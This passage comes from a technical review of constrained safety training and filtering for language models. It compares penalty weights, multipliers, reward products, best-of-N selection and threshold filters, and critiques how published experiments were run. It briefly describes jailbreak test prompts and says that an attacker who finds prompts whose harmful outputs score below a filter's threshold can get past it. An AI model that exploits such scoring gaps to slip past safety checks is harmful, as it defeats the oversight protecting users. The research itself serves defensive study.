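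This design is much better than a comparison of the two complete methods, but the size of the penalty's advantage may depend on how well the team tuned each run. Safe RLHF's multiplier starts at 1, and its learning rate suits costs that range over many units. CS-RLHF's costs never exceed 1, and the team found that this scale needed a weight of about 20. If the third policy used Safe RLHF's first-round settings and its average cost stayed 0.2 above the limit, the multiplier would need about 475 updates to climb from 1 to 20, but Safe RLHF's first round lasted only about 300 steps. At the learning rate of the later rounds, the multiplier would need about 120 updates.

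The second policy has the reverse problem, because a weight of 20 is a much heavier penalty on Safe RLHF's unbounded costs than on a probability. A limit of 0.4 also means something different for those costs. Pandit and colleagues list a single weight of 20 and describe no separate tuning for the mixed combinations.

They also describe training one policy per combination. In the 2026 tests of RAD, Chittepu and colleagues saw win rates vary by about 8 points between random seeds. If safety rates vary as much, a gain of 6.3 points from one pair of runs could be due to chance. The gain of about 20 points with the new cost model is harder to attribute to chance.

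### What happened at other weights

Pandit and colleagues tried two other settings for the penalty weight, again with 0.5 as the line between safe and unsafe. When the weight varied between 3 and 10 during training, nearly half of the previously unsafe jailbreak responses moved into the safe region. With the weight fixed at 30, every plotted response fell in the safe region, but many lost much of their helpfulness score.

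The paper attributes the weaker result of the first run partly to the instability of a changing weight. However, the changing weight never went above 10, so its penalty was at most a third as strong as in the fixed-weight run. Testing a fixed weight of 5 or 10, or a multiplier that could rise to 30, would show whether the size of the weight or its movement made the difference.

The loss of helpfulness at a weight of 30 also suggests that training did not find the theoretically best policy. Under a rectified penalty on the average cost, every weight above the optimal multiplier has the same best policy. If 20 was already above that multiplier, raising the weight to 30 should not have reduced helpfulness, and the best policy should still have given some unsafe responses where they earned more reward, up to the limit on average cost.

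The training code may explain this result. When a small batch's average cost exceeds the limit, the code adds the cost gradient multiplied by the weight, without scaling down the update as Safe RLHF does by dividing by 1 + λ. With a weight of 30, cost counts 30 times as much as reward in such an update. This can push the policy's cost far below the limit, after which the penalty switches off and later updates have to recover the lost reward. The fixed weight seems to work partly by making the policy safer than the constraint requires, which also makes it less useful.

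Choosing the weight this way takes a lot of compute, because each additional weight needs another policy training run. A full CS-RLHF training cycle took 232 to 240 GPU-hours. Pandit and colleagues criticise multiplier methods for the burden of tuning, but a fixed weight also needs tuning, across runs instead of within one.

### Methods without reinforcement learning

Some methods avoid reinforcement learning and train directly on pairs of responses, which makes it cheaper to try different weights. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, combine DPO with a multiplier. Their method, C-DPO, repeats three steps:

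1. It scores the responses in an existing preference dataset with r − λc and picks new winners from those scores, as the one-shot method of Huang and colleagues does.
2. It trains a model on the new pairs with DPO.
3. It measures the average cost of that model's responses and lowers λ if the cost is under the limit, or raises it if the cost is over.

Unlike Safe RLHF, C-DPO trains a model with one value of λ before changing λ. Each model is therefore trained with a fixed linear weight, and updating the multiplier sets the next weight to try.

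Liu and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B and set the limit at 0. They sampled five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts and scored them with reward and cost models. They scored Beaver-v1, the model from Safe RLHF's first round, in the same way. The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes costs follow a bell curve with the average and spread the paper reports.

| Model | Weight on cost | Average reward | Average cost | Estimated share of responses above 0 |
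|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | None | 1.78 | 10.63 | 71% |
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 6.16 | 12.45 | 75% |
| C-DPO | 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 49% |
| C-DPO | 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 22% |
| Beaver-v1 | Adjusted | 0.39 | −11.64 | 13% |

The model with a weight of 0.4 narrowly met the limit. The five responses to a prompt tend to resemble one another, so the standard error of its average cost is somewhere between 0.17 and 0.37, and the average of −0.58 probably does meet the limit. Liu and colleagues call it the best policy under this limit because it has the highest reward of the three that meet it. But nearly half of its responses may be unsafe by the cost model's scores. Peng and colleagues counted 9.4% of Beaver-v1's responses as unsafe on another test set, so the estimate of 13% for that model is at least in the right range.

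Beaver-v1 also met the limit, but by a wide margin and with much less reward. Part of the reward shortfall comes from its older starting model, Alpaca-7B, so it can't be compared cleanly with C-DPO. The wide margin is strange for a multiplier method. If the average cost had stayed 11.64 below the limit during training, the first-round settings would have cut λ from 1 to 0.1 in about 80 updates, and the policy would have started to trade safety for reward. Either the cost fell this low only near the end of training, or the training prompts led to higher-cost responses than the test prompts did.

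SACPO uses the formula for the best policy under a linear penalty, which splits into two factors:

$$\pi_\lambda\;\propto\;\Big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\big(r/\beta\big)\Big]\,\exp\!\big(-\lambda c/\beta\big)$$

The part in brackets is the best policy for helpfulness alone. Developers can therefore train on helpfulness first, then use the result as the reference policy for training on harmlessness with a KL coefficient of β/λ. Choosing this second coefficient fixes the weight, and the procedure does not adjust the weight if the finished model is too harmful. In Peng and colleagues' tests, SACPO met the threshold of 0 when it started from Alpaca-7B but not when it started from Llama3.2-3B.

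The one-shot method is the most direct test of a fixed linear weight set to its theoretical value. Its trained models came close to their predicted safety improvements.

Adjusting the multiplier during training does not guarantee that a model will meet the cost limit either. Safe RLHF, which does this, missed the two strictest of the five thresholds that Chittepu and colleagues tried in 2025. In all of these tests, a cost model scored the responses.

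### A multiplier that moves before the policy

The 2026 experiment in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* falls between the two approaches. Its algorithm takes several steps to raise or lower the multiplier before every policy update, and keeps it between zero and a maximum, Λ. If those steps find the best multiplier each time, the penalty becomes

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le\Lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau\big)\;=\;\Lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau\big)$$

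because λ jumps to its maximum when the average cost is over the limit and to zero when it is under. The right-hand side is CS-RLHF's rectified penalty with a fixed weight of Λ. A multiplier that moves slowly can settle at a value that balances reward and cost, while one that moves very fast acts as an on/off switch.

The experiment fine-tuned the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and tracked the sum of a helpfulness cost and λ times the harm cost. This total fell steadily and then levelled off, which suggests that training settled. The fall is weak evidence about harm, because the total also falls when the policy becomes more helpful but stays just as harmful. It can even fall when the policy doesn't change. For example, if the average harm cost is 2 and λ drops from 1 to 0.5, the total drops by 1.

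The accompanying convergence proof requires the objective to curve downwards in the multiplier. A cost limit makes the objective linear in the multiplier, so the proof covers constrained training only if developers add a term that curves downwards.

### Why a weight of 20 can be weaker than a weight of 1

A weight sets how much reward one unit of cost is worth, and each cost model defines its own unit. If developers convert the costs in the running example to probabilities with the function σ, as CS-RLHF does with its classifier's output, the refusal's cost changes from −4 to 0.02, the safe answer's from −2 to 0.12, and the harmful answer's from +4 to 0.98. The order of the responses stays the same, but the gap between the harmful and safe answers shrinks from 6 to 0.86.

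With no KL penalty and a limit of 0.5 on the average probability, the optimal multiplier is 2.3, about seven times the earlier value of 1/3. A rectified penalty with a weight of 1, three times the weight needed on the original scale, would now leave the policy giving the harmful answer every time. The limit is also looser, since an average probability of 0.5 allows the harmful answer 44% of the time, while an average cost of 0 on the original scale allows it 33% of the time. The limit would have to be 0.41 to allow 33%.

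Rewards have arbitrary units as well, and RePO's scaling of its reward signal strengthened the penalty as much as multiplying its weight by ten or twenty would. Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ also changes the effect of a given λ.

The outcomes are also hard to compare across papers, because each team chose its own prompts and judges. The table shows how much the measured harm of Safe RLHF policies varied.

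| Measured by | Prompts | Judge | Responses judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, after round 3 | Their own evaluation set | Annotators | 2.45% |
| Peng and colleagues, after round 1 | Safe RLHF test set | Safe RLHF cost model | 9.4% |
| Peng and colleagues, after round 1 | Mostly different hostile prompts | GPT-4o | 48.8% |
| Pandit and colleagues | JailbreakBench | People | 43% |
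| Pandit and colleagues | 120 of their own jailbreak prompts | CS-RLHF cost model | 82% |

The policies differ too, but the two middle rows come from the same released model, and its unsafe share was about five times as high when the prompts and judge changed. Therefore, if one paper reports 8.5% for a fixed weight and another reports 2.45% for a multiplier, that does not show that the multiplier is safer.

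### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would start every run from the same model and use the same prompts, reward model, cost model and threshold. It would also match the KL coefficient after any division by 1 + λ, and the number of policy updates. Then only the penalty would differ between three groups of runs:

- a linear penalty with an adjusted multiplier
- a linear penalty with the weight frozen at the value where the multiplier settled
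- a rectified penalty with several fixed weights, some of them well above that value

The comparisons by Dai and colleagues and by Pandit and colleagues lack the second group. If it matched the first group, adjusting the multiplier would only be a convenient way to find a weight. If it did worse, how the multiplier changed during training would itself matter, as it seemed to in Chamon and colleagues' image classifier.

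Each group would also need many random seeds. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 8 points, it takes about 15 runs per group for a true difference of 6 points to be twice its standard error. That many runs is practical for a model with a few billion parameters but requires a lot of computing for a large one. Tuning runs should count towards each method's total computing, since a sweep of seven weights uses seven times as much as a single adjusted run.

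The developers would then measure each final model's average cost on new prompts and compare it with the limit. They would also have people judge whether responses are harmful without knowing which method produced them. They should compare helpfulness only between models with similar measured harm. Otherwise a method can look safer because it reduced harm more than the limit required, as Beaver-v1 did, or more helpful because it barely met the limit, as C-DPO did at a weight of 0.4.

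## What can limit each response separately?

Under any finite penalty weight, a response can be helpful enough to outweigh its harm penalty. This is true even when the penalty applies to each response separately, as in the training method of Peng and colleagues. Developers can instead build a reward in which helpfulness does not make up for harm, or check each response after the model has written it. All of these methods rely on scores, so a harmful response that the scorer rates as safe gets through.

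### Replacing the helpfulness score

Meta limited each response separately in fine-tuning its Llama 2 chat models (*Llama 2*, 2023). It trained one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness, each with scores between 0 and 1, and tagged the training prompts that might draw unsafe responses. A response received its safety score if its prompt was tagged or if that score was below 0.15, and its helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then reversed the sigmoid function that had produced the 0-to-1 scores, standardised the results and subtracted a KL penalty.

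Suppose that in the running example the safety score is σ(−c) and the helpfulness score is σ(r). Reversing the sigmoid gives back −c and r. Leaving out the standardisation, with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the best policies are:

| Prompt | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged as risky | 88% | 12% | 0.03% |
| Not tagged | 27% | 73% | 0.5% |

On the tagged prompt, the policy mostly refuses because usefulness adds no reward there. On the untagged prompt, the rule works much like a rectified penalty on each response, and the safe answer scores higher.

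The cutoff is lenient. A safety score of 0.15 corresponds to a cost of about 1.7 in this example, so a response with a cost of 1.5 would earn its full helpfulness score on an untagged prompt, although Safe RLHF would count it as unsafe. On Meta's own safety test set, 89% of the responses below the cutoff were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55% of all unsafe responses, leaving the rest to be caught by the tags.

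The rule can also rank an unsafe response above a safe one if the safe one is unhelpful enough. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 ranks above a curt refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.10. Making the unsafe response more helpful wouldn't raise its score.

### Multiplying the two scores

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a product of the two scores, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). They wanted to stop basing safety on how a request sounds. In their example, two prompts ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned when to refuse, fully answered the neutrally worded prompt but refused the one that sounded more like misuse.

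The new training scores the response itself. Each response gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and its reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy gets s = 1, one that clearly or severely violates it gets s = 0, and borderline violations get values in between. A response can get a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering a useful alternative. A bare refusal therefore gets a low h.

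Since h is at most 1, a response with safety score s cannot earn more than s. It beats a fully safe response only if that response's helpfulness is below s. Suppose the refusal in the example has h = 0.2, the safe answer 0.6 and the harmful answer 1. If the harmful answer has s = 0, the three rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0. If the safety model instead scores it as a borderline case, with s = 0.7, it earns 0.7 and beats the safe answer. Severe harm therefore earns nothing however helpful the response is, and mild harm still lowers the reward.

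A policy can still give an answer whose reward is zero. With equal reference probabilities and a KL penalty of β = 1, the best policy would give the harmful answer 25% of the time, because its reward is only 0.6 below the highest. With β = 0.1 the share falls to 0.2%. Developers who subtract a penalty can also make the harmful answer rarer by raising the penalty's weight, which widens that gap. With a product, they have to scale up the whole reward or lower β.

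The product does remove the offsetting that average-cost limits allow, because the reward for each response depends only on its own scores.

To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture and amount of safety training. One learned to refuse and the other learned safe completions. A reasoning model graded four responses from each to about 9,000 safety-related prompts drawn from ChatGPT use. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. The team also reports that its failures were milder and its responses more helpful.

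The comparison is well controlled for the training approach as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the product. The safe-completion version also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, and neither version had a cost limit. The helpfulness averages include only responses that the grader judged safe, so the two models' averages may cover different sets of prompts.

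The safety score also depends on what OpenAI's policy allows. For illicit behaviour, the test is now whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, a response can give a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not targeted instructions. *ALTSTEER* (2026), one of a growing number of methods that aim for informative safe responses, keeps the refusal but steers its content towards explanations and safer alternatives.

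Meta's rule and OpenAI's rule act only through training, so they add no computation when the finished model answers a user. They make harmful responses rarer but do not block any.

### Choosing among several responses

Developers can also generate N candidate responses and return the best one. Pandit and colleagues score each candidate as

$$r-\mu\,\max(0,\;c-\tau)$$

and return the one with the highest score. In training they rectified the average cost, but here the penalty applies to each candidate separately.

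They prove that if at least one candidate's cost is within the threshold, a weight of at least R_max/ε ensures that the returned response's cost exceeds the threshold by at most ε. The proof has the same gap as their training theorem, and doubling the weight to 2R_max/ε again fixes this. As in training, a linear penalty with the corrected weight gives the same bound on cost but favours refusals over useful safe answers.

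Once developers have scored every candidate, they don't need a weight. They can discard the candidates above the threshold and return the most helpful of the rest, or a fixed refusal if none remain. The table compares these rules in the running example with ten candidates. On the ordinary prompt, the reference policy gives each response equally often. On the jailbreak prompt, it gives the harmful answer 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. Refusals make up the remainder.

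| Rule | Ordinary prompt: safe answer | Ordinary prompt: harmful answer | Jailbreak prompt: safe answer | Jailbreak prompt: harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 1.7% | 98.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Linear penalty, weight 1 | 1.7% | 0.002% | 8.7% | 81.7% |
| Rectified penalty, weight 1 | 98.3% | 0.002% | 9.6% | 81.7% |
| Discard above threshold, else refuse | 98.3% | 0% | 9.6% | 0% |

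On the jailbreak prompt, all ten candidates are harmful 82% of the time, so the condition in the proof fails and there is no safe candidate to select. Drawing 100 candidates would reduce this to 13% but require ten times as much sampling. The fallback refusal removes the problem at any N and makes the last rule a true per-response limit on the cost score.

Each reply takes N generations, plus a reward score and a cost score for every candidate. A larger N also gives the model more chances to produce a harmful response that the cost model misses.

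Pandit and colleagues tested their rule on 80 prompts with ten candidates each, and a human expert judged the chosen responses. With their own policy, 76 responses were safe and 73 were both safe and helpful. With the Safe RLHF policy, 49 were safe and 44 were both. These results reflect the difference between the two policies more than any benefit from choosing among candidates. In the team's earlier test of single responses, 93.6% of their policy's responses were safe, compared with 95% here, and 64.0% of Safe RLHF's were safe, compared with 61% here. The two tests used different random draws of prompts, so small changes could be due to chance, but the results show no sign of a large gain. This would be expected if most of the remaining unsafe responses had low cost scores.

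### Calibrating a weight for a frozen model

LARA, from Chittepu and colleagues, also chooses among candidates, but it uses a linear penalty and sets the penalty weight, λ, beforehand. The language model stays frozen. To find λ, the team drew 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, scored them, and used binary search to find the value at which the reweighted responses just met a limit on average cost. Binary search works because average cost never rises as λ increases. The calculation uses the same dual function as the one-shot method of Huang and colleagues.

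Because the calibration prompts may differ from the ones users send, the team repeated the search on 10,000 resampled versions of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the results. For each prompt, the system draws 20 candidate responses and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

The team then tried a range of weights on two models with 3 billion parameters. Weights below the calibrated value broke the limit, and weights above it met the limit but lost reward. A second sweep varied the limit itself for Llama-3.2-3B:

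| Limit on average cost | Calibrated λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | None exists | |

Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.5 takes ten times the penalty weight, and no weight reaches −5. The system can only return a response the frozen model has generated, and 20 candidates rarely include one with a much lower cost. The average cost changes by only about one point between no penalty and the largest useful one. Fine-tuning can lower the cost further because it can make rare low-cost responses common.

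These limits apply to the average, so individual responses can still exceed them. With best-of-N, the average can exceed them too. Chittepu and colleagues present the calibrated weight as exact for best-of-N, but the theory behind it describes a policy that draws each response at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, whereas best-of-N always returns the top candidate. In the running example with β = 1 and a limit of 0, the calibrated weight is 0.306. The harmful answer has the highest score at any weight below 1/3, so best-of-20 would return it more than 99.9% of the time, for an average cost of about 4.

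In the experiments the average cost stayed close to the limit, probably because the top candidate changes from harmful to safe at a different weight for each prompt, so the average over many prompts changes smoothly. Selecting a candidate at random, with probabilities based on the scores, would follow the theory more closely. Pandit and colleagues analyse one such method, which they call soft best-of-N, as a way to limit the damage from scoring errors. Random selection loses the guarantee for each response, because a harmful candidate always has some chance of being selected.

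On 1,024 test prompts, LARA's best-of-20 ranked first among the methods that leave the language model frozen, as scored by the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. Safe RLHF still had the best overall trade-off. GPT-4o-mini also rated the responses, and its scores for LARA hardly changed between no penalty, the calibrated weight and a larger weight.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73 across methods, compared with 0.13 for the released scoring models, and they recommend relying on the released models. But the ratings would also stay flat if the penalty lowered the cost scores without making the responses noticeably safer. Human labels could show which explanation is right.

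SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), applies a limit to each token. At every step, it samples completions from each of the most likely next tokens and scores them, then picks a multiplier meant to keep the expected harmlessness above a threshold. The limit still applies to an average, but only over possible continuations of a single response, so a safe reply to one prompt can't offset a harmful reply to another.

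The method requires a lot of computation. With ten candidate tokens per step, a 100-token reply takes at least 1,000 sampled completions. To save time, the method estimates the multiplier with a quadratic approximation instead of solving for it, so the limit may not hold exactly. A response that meets the threshold can also still be harmful. In the team's own check, GPT-4 judged just over 90% of the responses above a threshold of −12 to be harmless.

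### Blocking responses above a threshold

In *MultiRisk*, Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026) study filters that act when one of a response's scores exceeds its threshold. A developer ranks the scores by priority and attaches an action to each, such as declining to answer when the unsafety score is too high or adding a warning when the uncertainty score is too high. The filter takes the action for the first score in the ranking that exceeds its threshold. Once the thresholds are set, no response with an unsafety score above the limit reaches the user, so this is also a per-response limit on the score.

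MultiRisk also guarantees limits on average costs. The developer sets a budget for each action, such as declining at most 5% of prompts, and the algorithm uses a calibration set to find thresholds that keep the average cost of each action within its budget. The guarantee holds for any distribution of prompts, provided that new prompts come from the same source as the calibration set. Under mild conditions, the unused part of each budget shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of calibration examples.

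A smaller budget therefore raises the threshold and lets more harm through. Suppose the policy in the running example gives each of its three responses a third of the time, and the unsafety score is the cost. If the system may decline a third of the time, the threshold can be −2, which blocks every harmful answer. If it may decline only 10% of the time, the threshold has to rise to 4, which blocks none of them. The budget limits refusals, and the amount of harm still depends on how often the model produces it.

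Joshi and colleagues tested the method on safety data with two safety scores and an uncertainty score, and found that the average of each score came close to its budget. The filter needs only one generation and a few scores per reply, so it takes far less computation than best-of-20.

Developers who want to cap harm can turn the calibration around. Joshi and colleagues draw on an earlier method for a single constraint, conformal risk control, which can do this if people label the calibration responses as safe or harmful. The developer then picks the highest threshold that satisfies

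$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha$$

where n is the number of labelled responses, k is the number of harmful ones that the threshold would let through, and α is the highest acceptable probability of returning a harmful response. With 4,000 labelled responses and α = 0.1%, the threshold may let through at most three. The probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over prompts.

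Because people supply the labels, errors in the cost model now reduce helpfulness instead of safety on prompts like these. If the cost model scores a disguised harmful answer at −1, that answer would pass a threshold of 0. With enough such answers in the calibration set, the threshold must drop below −1, and the system declines any safe response that scores above the threshold. In the running example, the safe answer scores −2, so the system allows it. If the cost model scored it at −0.5, the system would block it too.

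Like the held-out test of average cost, this protection covers only prompts that resemble the calibration set. An attacker who finds a prompt that produces harmful responses scoring below the threshold can send it as often as they like.
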